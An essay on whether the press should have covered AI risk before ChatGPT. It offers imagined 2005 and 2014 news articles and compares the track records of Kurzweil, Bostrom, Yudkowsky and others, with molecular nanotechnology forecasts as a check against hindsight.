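It is easy to say after ChatGPT that newspapers should have done better, so it helps to write the missing article using only what a reporter could have known at the time. In autumn 2005 she had two news pegs. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in September, and in October five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. The year before, none had got as far as eight miles. The core of her article might have read:

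> Some computer scientists think a machine could one day design a better machine than people can, and that the new machine could then design an even better one. I. J. Good, a British codebreaker, described the idea forty years ago. No program comes close today. Ray Kurzweil expects computers to match people by 2029, but he bases his dates on the growth of computing power. Most of the researchers we called think it will take much longer or never happen. Researchers have been badly wrong about this before. A small institute in California worries that such a machine could be dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong, and nobody we spoke to knew how to rule that out.

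The poll at AI@50 the following summer suggests what these imaginary researchers would have told her. She would have had no grounds for a headline about extinction and no reason to write a second article the next month. Gilbert Burck had published much the same thing in *Fortune* in 1964, so a general magazine could clearly have run such an article.

By the end of 2014 she could have written a stronger article, because she could have begun with a company:

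> Google paid a reported £400 million this year for DeepMind, a London firm whose program taught itself to play Atari games by watching the screen. Its founders say they want to build general intelligence. When researchers recently polled the hundred most cited AI scientists, only 29 replied, and half of those gave at least even odds that machines would match people by 2050. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, thinks work on making such machines safe should start now, but others call that premature. Nobody has shown how to get from a program that plays Atari games to a machine that could do an office job.

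Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom did most of this and much more in November 2015. By that standard, the best of the mainstream press was about a year late. Most newspapers published nothing like it before 2022, and used Hawking's and Musk's warnings to liven up stories about other things. That seems a fair criticism, though not a very serious one.

Neither article would have prepared readers for ChatGPT. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models only in 2017. *Superintelligence* gives a good deal of space to other routes to superintelligence, such as copying a human brain into a computer, so a reporter who had followed Bostrom closely would have been watching for a different kind of system.

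### What else the same specialists predicted

Blaming editors for not listening to the specialists is fair only if the specialists were generally worth listening to. Kurzweil made the largest number of checkable predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected that by 2009 people would produce most of their text by talking to computers. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who was himself worried about AI, found fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 true. He did even worse with his predictions for 2019.

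Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI still has three years to run, but it looks much better now than when people laughed at it. So does Shane Legg's forecast from the end of 2011, which gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI and 2028 as the average. An editor who dismissed Kurzweil's forecast in 2009 because of his predictions about speech recognition would have been wrong, but she could not have known that at the time.

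Some of the sceptics' predictions have also proved correct. None of the senior researchers in Oren Etzioni's September 2016 poll expected superintelligence within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and no machine is far better than people in nearly every field.

Molecular nanotechnology is the best check against hindsight, because many of the same people took it just as seriously. K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), imagining tiny machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In about 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic date for a war fought with such machines was before 2015, and gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He was about 20, and has since disowned much of what he wrote in those years. Bostrom, who was older and more careful, listed possible causes of human extinction in 2002, roughly in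 order of likelihood, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, one place below the possibility that our world is a simulation that will be shut down.

Nobody has built the molecular machines Drexler described. In July 2008, at a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants how likely various dangers were to wipe out humanity by 2100. The median answer was 5% each for superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons. An editor who trusted these specialists would have had equal reason to cover both subjects, and could not have told from their answers which one would be newsworthy fifteen years later.
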